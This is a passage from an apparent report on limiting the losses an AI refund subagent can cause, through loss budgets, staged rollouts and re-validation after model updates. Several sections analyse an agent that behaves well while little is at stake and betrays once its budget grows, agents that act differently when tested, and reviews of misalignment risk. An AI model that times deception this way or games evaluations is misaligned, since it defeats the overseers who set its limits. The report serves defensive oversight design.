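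The method can also treat tests that share data or customers as if they were unfinished, which is useful if several candidates run on the same model. The method doesn't limit the money lost in the trials, so each candidate still needs its own loss budget.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies similar methods to findings about how AI models behave. There, one model proposes successive tests of another, and with enough tests, some apparent problems will be flukes.

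### From past safety to the next period

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the agent's error rate. An overseer deciding whether to raise the budget may care more about how likely it is that nothing goes badly wrong before the next review. For rare disasters, the rule of three requires more evidence than anyone can collect.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) studies this problem for self-driving vehicles. It uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates it as results arrive. Normally the assessor must specify all of those starting probabilities, which are hard to justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only one or two, and the rest are set to give the most pessimistic answer.

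In their simplest version, the assessor states only the probability P that the system has no dangerous fault. If it has one, its failure rate could be anything. After a period without an accident, the worst possibility is a rate low enough for the fault to have stayed hidden but high enough to cause an accident soon. Suppose P is 90% and the next period is five times as long as the past one. At the worst rate, a faulty system has a 69% chance of getting through the past period without an accident and a 16% chance of getting through the next. Updating on the safe record then gives at least a 94% chance that the next period will be safe.

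The answer depends only on P and the ratio between the two periods. To be 95% confident of no accident, an overseer needs:

| Length of the next period | Confidence needed at the start that there is no fault |
|---|---|
| One fifth of the safe record | 50% |
| Half the record | 72% |
| The same length | 82% |
| Five times the record | 92% |
| 100 times the record | 95% |

A modest initial belief can therefore support a short next step, and if that step is safe, it supports a longer one. If the workload is growing, the same amount of future work takes fewer days, so the pace of growth needs its own limit. In the last row, the safe record contributes almost nothing, and the overseer relies on its initial belief.

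This version suits simple components better than language models. The refund company could reasonably be 90% confident that the small program enforcing its $200 cap has no serious fault, but it couldn't be that confident about the agent. For complex systems, Bishop and colleagues suggest a weaker starting claim, that the failure rate is probably below some very small number. But then even the longest safe record can't make the prediction better than that number implies. Under the simple version, confidence also falls to zero after one accident, so it applies to events that should never happen, not to ordinary wrong refunds.

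Even a little doubt about the initial safety claim can largely determine the estimated accident risk. In an example from Strigini's (2025) workshop slides, an assessor is 90% sure that the chance of an accident per mission is one in ten million, but thinks it could otherwise be one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000. Operating without accidents lowers this figure by making the one-in-100 case less likely.

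### What survives a change?

All these methods assume that past and future refunds come from the same process. For an AI agent, that process includes the model, the prompt, the tools and the customers, and any of them can change. (A subagent that behaves well on purpose while little is at stake breaks the assumption too.)

A model can change without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured a strong effect in eight runs that used GPT-4o as an evaluator in May 2026. In June, the same procedure with the same dated model name showed no effect in any of eight runs. The paper attributes this to a silent update. This is a single case, but an overseer could check for such changes by regularly rerunning a fixed set of test cases.

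An update can also make a model better on average but worse on particular cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found this across six benchmarks, and no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which answers would become wrong. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which studied models that judge search results, switching to a newer model led to many more new mistakes with one prompt than with another. If customers seek out the refund agent's weak spots, new mistakes on a few kinds of case could outweigh a better average.

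The company can still use part of its record when the system changes. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays logged cases under a proposed change and sorts them by what the changed system does. If it acts exactly as before, the log already contains the result. If it stops, the overseer has to specify the loss from stopping. If it does something new, the overseer needs similar logged cases, a fresh run from a saved state, or a worst-case bound.

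The refund company could test a new model on old cases without paying anyone. If the new model approves a refund that the old one paid correctly, the company knows that the decision is correct. But a model that approved every request would also match the old one on all 300 correct refunds, so the company also has to replay the cases that the old agent refused. It should count a possible loss of up to $200 for each of these that the new model would pay, and lower that figure only if it has other evidence about the customer.

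Zhao and colleagues tested two changes to the safety controls of an agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment. The controls would refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 runs wasn't enough to decide whether to approve either change, because it didn't show what the agent would do after a refusal. Rerunning only the affected cases led to the same decisions as a live test and took half as many calls to the agent. This method works only if the rest of the system stays the same and the agent doesn't adapt to the change in advance.

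A company can also give old results partial weight. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise keeping either all of a record or none of it. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that it is no higher in summer than in winter. Given those beliefs, 1,000 safe winter scenarios count as much as about 120 safe summer ones when the aim is to show a rate below one in 1,000.

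With 200 safe summer scenarios, 1,000 winter ones raise confidence from 84% to 90%. Confidence then levels off as winter driving increases, because the assessor's doubt about the change remains. The exchange rate of 1,000 to 120 depends on the assessor's particular beliefs. The method doesn't yet cover changes to the system itself, so a company with a new model would need separate reasons to believe that it is no worse than the old one.

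The kind of change determines how much of the record is useful:

| Change | What the old record still supports |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Cases where a replay leads to the same action |
| New tool | Nothing about actions that only the new tool allows |
| New kind of task | The old limit for the old task only |
| Different mix of customers | Separate estimates for each kind of customer |

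Separate estimates for each customer group can be weak because each relies on fewer cases. If only 30 of the 300 correct refunds went to first-time customers, the company can't rule out an error rate as high as 9.5% for that group.

Several recent proposals build such distinctions into the rules for agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) doesn't let expired or inapplicable evidence support wider authority, and it separates skill at analysis from skill at acting alone. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for coding agents. An agent earns a level for one class of task and loses it automatically if a model upgrade or other change makes its results worse.

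Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, also grant autonomy one skill at a time. They require a person to approve each promotion but let software demote the agent immediately. An agent qualifies partly by needing few corrections. They warn that a low correction rate may only mean the reviewer has stopped paying attention, and recommend planting known mistakes to see if the reviewer catches them. Their formula also requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three review periods earlier, so an agent that never needed correction could never qualify.

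When the refund agent's model changes, the company can keep the budget it has already released, but the evidence for a raise may not apply to the new version. The company can therefore return to its original $10,000 limit while it tests the new version. If open refunds from the old version already fill that limit, the new version has to wait before paying any refunds.

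## How fast can exposure grow from one stage to the next?

Even with good evidence for a larger budget, the company has to choose how much more work to hand over at once. Software companies make a similar choice when they release an update. In a phased release, they first give the update to a small random share of users and compare those users with the rest. They increase the share if the results look good and withdraw the update if they don't. Engineers often call the first small stage a canary release.

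Many developers expand a release on a fixed schedule. Apple's App Store, for example, can release an app update in preset steps over seven days. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) instead calculates the size of each stage from the results so far.

### Sizing a stage

The company first sets a total loss budget and the probability of ruin it will tolerate over the whole release. The loss is how much worse the combined results of users who get the update are than they would have been without it, so gains on some users offset losses on others.

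The company then divides the tolerance among the stages. A release avoids ruin only if it gets through every stage, so the chances multiply:

**(1 − tolerance of stage 1) × … × (1 − tolerance of stage T) ≥ 1 − total tolerance**

If a total tolerance of 5% is split equally across ten stages, each stage gets 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or 0.51%. If the company doesn't know how many stages it will need, it can make the tolerance of stage t proportional to 1/t². The first stage then gets 3.1% and the tenth 0.03%, and the total stays within 5% however many stages there are.

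Before each stage, the algorithm does the following:

1. It uses all earlier results to estimate the average outcome with and without the update, and how uncertain both averages are.
2. It estimates the loss so far. Nobody can observe this directly, because no user both gets the update and goes without it, so the algorithm fills in the missing outcomes from the users who went without.
3. It finds the largest number of new users for which the chance of exceeding the budget stays within the stage's tolerance.
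4. It gives the update to that many users, up to half of those in the stage, since two equal groups allow the most precise comparison. If no number passes, nobody new gets the update.

In the paper's simulations, the budget is 500 and each of ten stages has 500 users. Outcomes vary between users with a variance of 10 in each group. Before the release, the algorithm assumes that each group's average is zero, with a variance of 100. If losses follow a normal distribution, a tolerance of 0.51% corresponds to 2.57 standard deviations, so every stage has to satisfy

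**expected total loss + 2.57 × standard deviation of the total loss ≤ 500**

With m users in the first stage, the expected loss is zero and the variance is 200m² + 20m. The first term comes from not knowing the two averages (100 + 100), an error that all m users share. The second comes from differences between individual users (10 + 10 each). The left side of the condition is 474 for 13 users and 510 for 14, so 13 of the 500 users get the update.

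Nearly all of that variance comes from the initial assumption. If the company assumed a variance of 1 for each average instead of 100, the first stage would have 132 users. An overconfident guess can make the first stage ten times too large.

The later stages depend on the results. The next table applies the same formulas and assumes that each group's observed average equals its true average. In practice, the average of only 13 users would often be off by almost 1.

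| Stage | Users, if the update loses 1 per user | Users, if it gains 1 per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 139 | 250 |
| 3 | 139 | 250 |
| 4 | 35 | 250 |

The good update reaches the maximum in the second stage, but the harmful one also grows tenfold, because the first results remove most of the uncertainty that kept the first stage small. After stage two, the harmful update's estimated loss per user is 3.6 standard deviations from zero, so it is almost certainly harmful. The algorithm still gives it to 139 more users, because it is designed to reach as many as the budget allows. An overseer should add a rule to stop once a test that stays valid under repeated checking shows that the subagent is worse than the baseline, even if budget remains.

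Li and colleagues prove that the chance of ruin is at most 5% if the outcomes follow this model. This limit applies to the average over all the updates the initial assumption allows, so the risk from a particular bad update can be higher.

### How often did the budget run out?

The final version of the paper, *Balance Risk and Reward*, gives results from 5,000 simulated releases for each of five kinds of outcome, all with a budget of 500 and a tolerance of 5%:

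| Outcomes | Releases that ended in ruin |
|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1.22% |
| Normal, with each user's outcomes with and without the update correlated | 1.52% |
| Only two possible values | 1.30% |
| Extreme values more common than in a normal distribution | 1.24% |
| Effect falls by 1 at every stage | 18.28% |

In the first four cases, the update almost certainly makes each user's outcome worse by 1 on average. For the normal case, the paper gives averages of 0 without the update and 1 with it, which would make the update beneficial, but the sign looks like an error. The parameters for the third and fourth rows both give an effect of −1. A gain of 1 per user would also make ruin, a total loss of 500, practically impossible, yet ruin was about as common in the normal case as in those two cases.

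Ruin was rarer than 5% partly because the early stages use very little of their tolerance. If 13 users lose 1 each on average, the total loss is about 13, with a standard deviation of 16, so losses at that stage should stay far below 500.

The control failed when the effect kept getting worse. The algorithm gives old and new results equal weight, so its estimate lags behind the actual effect. With 250 users in a stage, a loss of 2 per user uses up the entire budget. Li and colleagues expected this failure, because their guarantee requires the effect to stay roughly constant or improve. A subagent that deliberately behaved worse once it had more work would cause the same problem.

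None of the five cases has rare, large losses like those from wrong refunds. Even in the two-valued case, both values are common, with probabilities of 58% and 42%. An agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong has a 25% chance of getting its first 13 right. If the company estimated the variance from those 13 results, the estimate would be zero, and the company could jump straight to the maximum. For other kinds of outcome, Li and colleagues also describe a more cautious version that replaces the normal distribution with a cruder bound. With the settings above, that bound would allow only two users in the first stage.

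The algorithm also needs the results of one stage before it can size the next. If refunds take 60 days to settle, ten stages take 600 days.

### Keeping budget for later stages

The harmful update in the earlier table has an expected loss of 326 after four stages. If its developers then fix it, they have little budget left for releasing the improved version. Li and colleagues therefore let the company set a stricter limit on total losses for the early stages.

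In one simulation, an update lost 2 per user at first, improved by 0.5 at each stage and became beneficial in stage six. Limiting total losses to 400 for the first five stages, and to 500 after that, led to faster growth once the update had improved. Saving most of the tolerated risk for later stages also helped.

A reserve makes sense for an AI subagent too, because the company will probably correct its instructions after seeing the first mistakes. The old results then make the new version look worse than it is, which slows the growth in exposure but doesn't endanger the budget. If a change makes the agent worse, the old results make it look better than it is, as in the simulation that failed.

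Li and colleagues also compared their algorithm with a six-stage release at LinkedIn. They used the real release schedule and the real averages and variances for each group, but simulated the individual outcomes, which were private, and divided the number of users by 10,000. LinkedIn's schedule roughly matched the algorithm's when the algorithm had a budget of 1,500, a tolerance of 1% and a limit of 400 in the early stages.

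This is weak evidence for the algorithm. LinkedIn's data scientists had no explicit budget, and a rough match isn't surprising when there are three settings to adjust. The update was also harmless on the metric used, with an average effect between zero and +0.0011 per user, so the comparison couldn't show whether the algorithm limits the damage from a bad release.

### Fixed steps

An earlier LinkedIn method, from Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, chooses among fixed steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users. Apart from minimum values for the two shares, it calculates the risk of each step as

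**risk = size of the effect × share of users the feature affects × share who get the new version**

Suppose a feature changes revenue per affected user by 4% and affects half of all users. The risk is 0.2% at the 10% step and 0.5% at the 25% step. If the company tolerates 0.25%, it can go to 10%. The method repeats the test every day and moves to the largest step that passes.

Xu and colleagues replayed this method on data from 484 past experiments. It moved 71% of them up to half of users, in a median of 12 days, and flagged the rest as too risky. That was about half the time the expanded experiments had actually taken. Whenever the method recommended an increase after one day of data, it still did so after seven.

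Moving slowly can even lose more money. If an update lowers revenue by 1%, running it for two weeks on 10% of users loses more than running it for two days on 50%, and Xu and colleagues note that the longer trial still wouldn't detect the loss. This argument applies to small, steady losses. If a subagent might do something disastrous, a small first stage is still worth the delay.

SQR doesn't enforce a loss budget, though. It tests each step separately, so a release can pass every test while its losses add up. It also moves up a step if the data are still inconclusive after seven days. The refund agent would have few settled results by then. If it started at 1% of cases and moved up one step a week, it would handle half of all cases after 28 days, before the first 60-day period ended. LinkedIn accepted up to a 20% chance of wrongly judging a risky step safe because it could identify bad experiments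 quickly, which the refund company can't do.

A fixed schedule works better if each step waits for the previous one to settle. The company could double the number of open refunds whenever a batch settles with few enough mistakes. The number would then grow from 50 to 400 in 180 days, or in 15 days if staff checked every refund on day five. Under worst-case accounting, 400 open refunds require a loss budget of $80,000, so each doubling means raising the loss limit.

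Doubling the batch size at each stage is quite aggressive for rare, dangerous faults, because each new batch is larger than all the earlier ones combined. In the simplest model from Bishop and colleagues, to be 95% confident that the next batch will be safe, you would then have to start out more than 82% confident that the agent has no such fault.

### Releasing new versions of an AI agent

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) applies staged release to AI systems. For high-risk uses, it recommends a shadow deployment, in which staff at first record the model's output without acting on it. It suggests limited rollouts, with stopping criteria set in advance, where the model directly influences what users do.

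*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) considers agents that propose changes to their own prompts, memory or tools. Each change has to pass a test on new cases before a small canary release. The updated agent must improve on the current version in at least one main goal without falling too far below a fixed older version on any protected ability. A good score can't make up for breaking a mandatory rule, such as a limit on which tools the agent may use.

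The fixed older version is included because small declines add up. If ten updates in a row each raise the refund agent's error rate by half a percentage point, the rate goes from 2% to 7%, well above the break-even point of about 4.8%, although no single update looks serious. Lonkar tested the statistics only in a simulation, so their value for a working agent is unknown.

Changing conditions make it harder to compare versions. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the data change that prompted an update may also corrupt the new version, and that conditions can keep shifting during the comparison. The refund company can reduce this problem by assigning customers at random to the old and new versions in the same week.

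### When to cut back

Li and colleagues' algorithm shrinks a stage when little budget remains, but the company should usually act sooner. It could set these rules in advance:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Three wrong refunds in a batch of 50 | Pause new refunds and examine the mistakes |
| The provider changes the model | Return to the original limit and test again |
| Reports of wrong refunds stop arriving because of a fault | Pause until someone fixes it |
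| A loss exceeds the assumed worst case | Remove the agent's access to payments |

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) likewise treats a new version of the underlying model as a reason to validate an agent again. The last trigger needs the strongest response because, if the agent manages to pay a $300 refund, the $200 charge may be too low for every open refund.

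An agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong would set off the first trigger in 8% of batches, and one that gets 10% wrong would do so in 89%. Evidence with that many false alarms would be too weak to justify raising the limit, but it is good enough to justify a pause. Pausing a good agent gives up $5.80 per case. If a trick is making half of the refunds wrong, continuing costs $95 per case, so pausing is worthwhile even if the chance of such a trick is only 6%.

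Cuts also have to be fast. In Mohammadi's simulation of a shared shock, raising the charge for each purchase once the software detected the shock helped only if detection was almost immediate. When detection came five time steps late in a 50-step rush, the purchasing agents together still exceeded their shared limit in 39% of runs, compared with 59% without detection. Detection ten steps late was no better than none.

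A company can also tighten limits gradually. Mohammadi's design uses more cautious charges and gives low-value work less priority as the remaining budget shrinks. When the remaining reserve can't cover an action, *Insuring Every Action* (2026) lets the system switch to a safer one or ask for approval.

#### Work already under way

A raise takes effect immediately, but a cut can't remove exposure that already exists. Suppose the company has raised the limit to $20,000, the agent has 90 refunds of $200 open, and realised losses are $400. If the company then cuts the limit to $10,000, its total losses could still reach $18,400, and the agent can't pay another refund until 43 of the open ones prove correct. The company therefore needs to make the cut while it can still afford to lose the refunds that are already open.

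What the company can do depends on how far each case has gone:

- **Not started:** staff take over the case.
- **Payment still on hold:** staff check it and cancel it if necessary.
- **Partly finished:** staff find a safe place to stop, since stopping halfway could leave a customer paid but the order still marked as unpaid.
- **Paid:** the $200 stays on the account, and staff check the refund early if they can.

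Restoring an earlier version of the agent doesn't change any of this because, as Lonkar notes, it can't undo what the agent has already done outside the system.

Someone with authority can approve urgent cases individually. Mohammadi's design records these exceptions in a separate allowance, so they don't look like free room in the ordinary budget. They still increase the total the company can lose.

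#### Restoring the limit

The company should find out why the results got worse before it restores the old limit. Weber and Taneja distinguish between cases where the agent has become worse, the professional's methods have changed or the measure has changed. Only the first calls for returning to an earlier version. They also base demotion on the correction rate over many outputs, so that ordinary variation doesn't repeatedly change the agent's level. To regain its previous level, the agent has to meet all the promotion criteria again and get new human approval.

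Detailed records can make the cut smaller. If all the wrong refunds went to first-time customers, the company can send those cases to staff and leave the rest with the agent. A count of mistakes alone wouldn't show that pattern. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records without the type of each failure can lead an assessor to dangerously overestimate software's reliability, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

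## What if a subagent behaves well only while little is at stake?

The tests and staged increases described so far use an agent's past results to predict its future ones. This fails if whoever controls the agent behaves well only until the budget is worth stealing. A good record leads to a higher limit, which lets the controller steal more. But the controller would also give up more income by cheating, because honest work pays more at a larger scale.

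In the refund example, suppose an outside seller provides the agent and earns $5 for each refund it handles. The seller could instead have the agent send refunds to accomplices. A model could also do this on its own if training gave it aims that nobody intended, but a seller's incentives are easier to measure in dollars.

### When does betrayal pay?

If the company ends the arrangement once it discovers a betrayal, cheating pays when

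**gain from betrayal now > honest income per period ÷ (1 − δ)**

The discount factor δ is what a dollar next period is worth to the seller today. It is below 1 because people prefer money sooner and because the arrangement may end before then. The right side is the value of staying honest, which is this period's income, plus δ times the next period's, plus δ² times the one after that, and so on.

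With a $10,000 budget, the agent can pay 50 refunds every 60 days. Honest work then earns the seller $250 per period, and a betrayal brings in $10,000, so the two are worth the same when δ is 0.975. A seller who sees a one in ten chance each period of losing the contract to a competitor has a δ of at most 0.9, which makes honest work worth at most $2,500, so that seller would cheat.

Handling ten times as many refunds multiplies both the subagent's fees and its potential gain from betrayal by ten, so it doesn't change whether betrayal is profitable. Raising the maximum refund from $200 to $2,000 while keeping the $5 fee increases only the potential gain from betrayal. A company that wants to delegate more work is therefore safer adding more refunds than allowing larger ones.

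If the company announces that it will replace the agent in December, the seller has no reason to stay honest in the final batch. A company that foresees this won't hand over that batch, so the one before it becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier batch, back to the first. This situation is common with AI agents because providers often announce in advance when they will retire a model. The company can wait until most of the open refunds have settled before telling the seller about a replacement.

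### Building credibility in order to spend it

That backward reasoning assumes the company knows that the seller cares only about money. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies someone deciding whether to trust a partner whose motives are uncertain. The partner can show reliability only through actions, such as giving accurate information or doing useful work. An enemy therefore has a reason to act like a friend to gain credibility, and then "cash in" when enough is at stake.

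The victim does benefit in the meantime. If the refund agent gets 300 refunds right, the company saves the staff time whatever the seller's motive was. What the company can't do is infer the motive from the record. Suppose it starts with these beliefs:

| Kind of agent | Probability before the trial | Chance of 300 correct refunds | Probability after 300 correct refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: 0.1% of refunds wrong | 60% | 74% | 82% |
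| Careless: 5% of refunds wrong | 30% | almost zero | almost zero |
| Waiting for a raise, no mistakes until then | 10% | 100% | 18% |

The perfect record rules out the careless agent, which is all that the rule of three can establish. But the probability that the agent is waiting for a higher limit before it misbehaves has nearly doubled, because such an agent is even more likely than a careful one to produce a perfect record.

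### Starting small

Watson's answer is to start with stakes so low that a bad partner reveals itself while it can do little damage. In Watson (1999), *Starting small and renegotiation*, two partners who are unsure of each other jointly set the stakes of their relationship, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. In a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson shows that good partners can end up cooperating however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

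This can work if the first stake is small enough. If the company thinks there is a 99% chance that the seller is a cheat, risking one $200 refund costs it $198 on average. That is worth paying if an honest seller would later bring in more than $19,800. But the calculation only holds if a cheat would take the $200 instead of waiting for more.

Whether a cheat waits depends on how fast the budget grows. With n refunds open, cheating now brings in $200 × n. Waiting one period earns $5 × n in fees and then the chance to take the next budget, which is worth δ times as much today. So the seller waits if

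**next period's budget ÷ this period's budget > 0.975 ÷ δ**

A seller with a δ of 0.9 waits if the budget grows by more than 8.3% per period. If the company doubles the budget after each batch, even a seller with a δ of 0.5 will wait. The seller then betrays the company when the budget stops growing, which is also when the budget is largest.

Sobel and Watson allow for only one kind of bad partner. With several kinds, those who can gain the most wait the longest. Suppose two fraudsters each have a δ of 0.9 and lose $5 on every honest refund. One has to share the proceeds and keeps only $20 of each stolen refund, while the other keeps all $200. The budget must grow by more than 39% per period for the first to wait, but only by more than 14% for the second. At 25% growth, the first would steal immediately and be caught, while the second would still have a perfect record.

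The company also has to keep to its schedule. After a few honest batches, it will be tempted to skip ahead, on the assumption that any cheat would have acted by now. A dishonest seller who expects this has a reason to wait before cheating. Watson finds that good and bad partners separate quickly in the best arrangements they could commit to, but not in the one that survives a strict test for renegotiation. A company can make its commitment more credible by building the schedule into the software that enforces the budget, so that a manager can't speed it up during a busy week.

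### Do the assumptions fit AI subagents?

The threat of losing future work only deters a partner who values that work. Nobody knows what discount factor δ, if any, describes a language model. A model that handles each case in a separate session might place no value on later sessions, and then the threat would have no effect. A model whose copies all share an aim could be extremely patient. As δ approaches 1, a hostile agent has a reason to wait even if the limit grows very slowly, provided it loses nothing by behaving well.

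A partner's type is also fixed in these models, but an AI agent can be reliable on one kind of task and not on another, and an update can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations of the company's own assessment. Some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.)

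The betrayal inequality also depends on the company recognising a betrayal when it happens. A stolen refund may take 60 days to discover and can look like an honest mistake. An honest agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong has a 64% chance of at least one mistake in a batch of 50, so the company can't end the arrangement after a single wrong refund. If it tolerates any error rate up to the break-even point of about 4.8%, such an agent's seller could add about eight stolen refunds to every 300, worth $1,600, without exceeding the tolerated rate. The loss budget still covers the stolen refunds that someone discovers.

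Finally, a cheat must not be able to return under another name. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) considers networks where new identities cost almost nothing, and argues that a reputation should take longer to earn than to lose. But a harsher loss gives people more reason to abandon a damaged identity, so a new identity must be worth less than a damaged one. If the refund company gave every newcomer $10,000, one seller could take that amount every 60 days under a new name, or about $60,000 a year. The company therefore needs a combined limit for all newcomers, as in the Influence Limiter.

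Prost also recommends holding back rewards until the slowest evidence arrives. For the refund company, that would mean paying each $5 fee after 60 days. This is sensible but weak, since only $250 of the seller's money is at risk on a batch that could lose $10,000. Prost's simulations, which used synthetic data, also revealed a problem with relying on complaints, which the system could rarely settle because the necessary evidence was seldom available.

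### Tenfold raises and earned raises

Suppose the agent has paid 300 correct refunds and the company values each at $5. That is half of the staff time it saves, which leaves a margin for mistakes that nobody has found. The agent has then delivered $1,500. A tenfold rule would multiply its budget by ten, while an earned rule would add only the $1,500:

| Rule | New budget | Refunds open at once | Worst later loss | Worst net loss after subtracting the $1,500 |
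|---|---|---|---|---|
| No raise | $10,000 | 50 | $10,000 | $8,500 |
| Earned | $11,500 | 57 | $11,500 | $10,000 |
| Tenfold | $100,000 | 500 | $100,000 | $98,500 |

Under the earned rule, the worst net loss stays at $10,000 however long the agent behaves well, because every extra dollar it could lose matches a dollar it has already delivered. If it later cheats, it can wipe out at most those contributions and the original budget.

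The tenfold rule also gives a dishonest seller a reason to build up the record that the company is looking for. With a δ of 0.9 and a fixed budget, the seller would cheat in the first batch and take $10,000. If the seller knows that the budget will grow to $100,000 after six honest batches, waiting to cheat is worth about $54,000 today, including the fees.

Under the earned rule, the budget grows slowly. Each $200 of budget earns $5 every 60 days, a growth rate of 2.5%. At that rate, the budget takes 4.6 years to double and 15 years to reach $100,000. If staff check every refund on day five, the budget can grow twelve times as fast and reach $100,000 in about 15 months, but then the rule depends on how many mistakes they miss.

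This caution is expensive if the agent is honest, since the tenfold rule would deliver about $15,000 in the second year, compared with $1,800 under the earned rule. But a betrayal right after the raise would cost $88,500 more under the tenfold rule. Over that one year, the tenfold raise is worth it on average if the chance of betrayal is below about 13%, and the company can't tell from 300 correct refunds whether it is.

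A company that can survive a $100,000 loss may reasonably take that chance. It should then treat the other $88,500 as new money at risk, since the agent's past work hasn't paid for it.

### When nobody intended a betrayal

An agent can do well with a small budget and badly with a large one without anyone planning it, because the company might give it harder cases after raising the budget. Suppose it gets 1% of refunds wrong for private customers and 10% wrong for business customers. If the company first gives it only private customers' refunds and later a mix in which 40% come from business customers, its error rate rises from 1% to 4.6%, although the agent hasn't changed.

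It might also face new situations, such as its first Christmas season. Or fraudsters who have been waiting for larger payouts might notice that it now pays out more and start to target it. In those cases the agent may do worse even though it wasn't waiting for larger stakes itself.

The agent may also have behaved well earlier only because it couldn't do anything else. If it couldn't work out how to edit the customer database, for example, its perfect record of leaving the database alone stops being useful once a new model or tool makes the edit possible.

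To look for the cause, the company can mix familiar cases in with the new ones and check whether the agent still handles them correctly. If it does, harder tasks are the likely explanation. If it now gets familiar cases wrong and the money goes to a few connected accounts, someone is probably stealing. A cheat who knows about this check could answer the familiar cases correctly and steal only on the new ones, so a good result doesn't prove that the agent is honest.

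Whether the agent is struggling or the seller was cheating, the company needs to pause new refunds before it knows the cause. In Li and colleagues' simulation with worsening effects, losses exceeded the budget far more often than intended, although nobody was dishonest. After the pause, an agent that struggles with business customers can go back to private ones, where its record still counts. But if the seller was cheating, the agent's earlier record is weak evidence of how it will handle any kind of case.

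#### Low risk because of limited ability

The same distinction arises with the most capable AI models. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that judgment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and considered the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

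The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR says there were no redactions and its conclusions didn't change during the process.

If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, that is a good reason to use it now but a poor reason to give its successor more authority, since the successor may lack the same limits. This may matter soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, again rates the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

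Conduct during tests is also imperfect evidence, because some models behave differently when they appear to be tested.

### Which protections depend on motive?

A cap on exposure works the same way whether the agent is honest, careless or hostile. The other protections vary:

| Protection | Does it hold if the agent has been waiting to cheat? |
|---|---|
| Cap on exposure, enforced outside the agent | Yes, if the company has measured the worst case correctly |
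| No access to the database or backups | Yes, for harm that requires that access |
| Deposit from the seller | Yes, up to the amount of the deposit |
| Earned raises | Yes, for the net loss, if the cap holds and the recorded value is real |
| Threat of losing future work | Only if the seller or agent values that work enough |
| Error rate estimated from past refunds | No |
| Statistical accounting based on that estimate | No |

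A deposit also reduces the incentive to cheat. A seller with a δ of 0.9 weighs $10,000 from a betrayal against $2,500 from honest work, so honesty is more profitable if a betrayal would forfeit a deposit of more than $7,500. The company benefits even if it doesn't know the seller's δ, because the deposit covers part of the loss if the seller cheats anyway.

A subagent with a hidden motive can do the most damage under statistical accounting. After 300 correct refunds, this method allowed about 3,100 open refunds on a $10,000 budget. A subagent that had been waiting for such a chance could make all of them wrong at once, costing the company $620,000.

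New abilities can also make the company's estimate of the worst case under the cap too low. An agent that learns to split one large payment into many small ones, or to persuade an employee to approve an exception, may cause losses that the $200 charge doesn't cover. The company therefore has to reassess the worst case whenever the agent gains a new ability or tool, even if its record is perfect.

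## How are AI agents limited today, and what has gone wrong?

Companies that use AI agents in late 2026 can switch on several kinds of limit. Most control how much an agent can spend on computing, or which actions it may take without asking. Hardly any account for the losses its finished work could still cause.

### Alerts and spending caps

Cloud providers charge by use, so a faulty agent that repeats a request all night can run up a large bill. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes two settings. An alerts-only budget sends emails but doesn't block use. A spend cap sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the chosen amount, then blocks new use of one service for the rest of the month.

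The programmer Willison (2026) argues in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that pay-by-use services should switch on a hard cap by default. Coding agents make it easy to start things that cost money, and a warning email doesn't stop the spending if the recipient is asleep. A default cap also protects people who never thought to set one. Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of over $10,000, though the usual objection is that they don't want their applications to fail because of a budget. Those who don't want the cap could tick a box to remove it.

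Suppose a faulty agent spends $600 an hour and reaches a $1,000 limit at midnight, and its owner wakes at eight:

| Kind of limit | Bill at 8 a.m. |
|---|---|
| Email alert | $5,800 |
| Cap that takes effect ten minutes late | $1,100, plus the cost of finishing requests already running |
| Cap that reserves each request's highest possible cost before it starts | At most $1,000 |

An agent can overshoot the second kind because the provider needs time to add up what the agent has used:

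**overshoot = spending rate × delay + cost of finishing requests already running**

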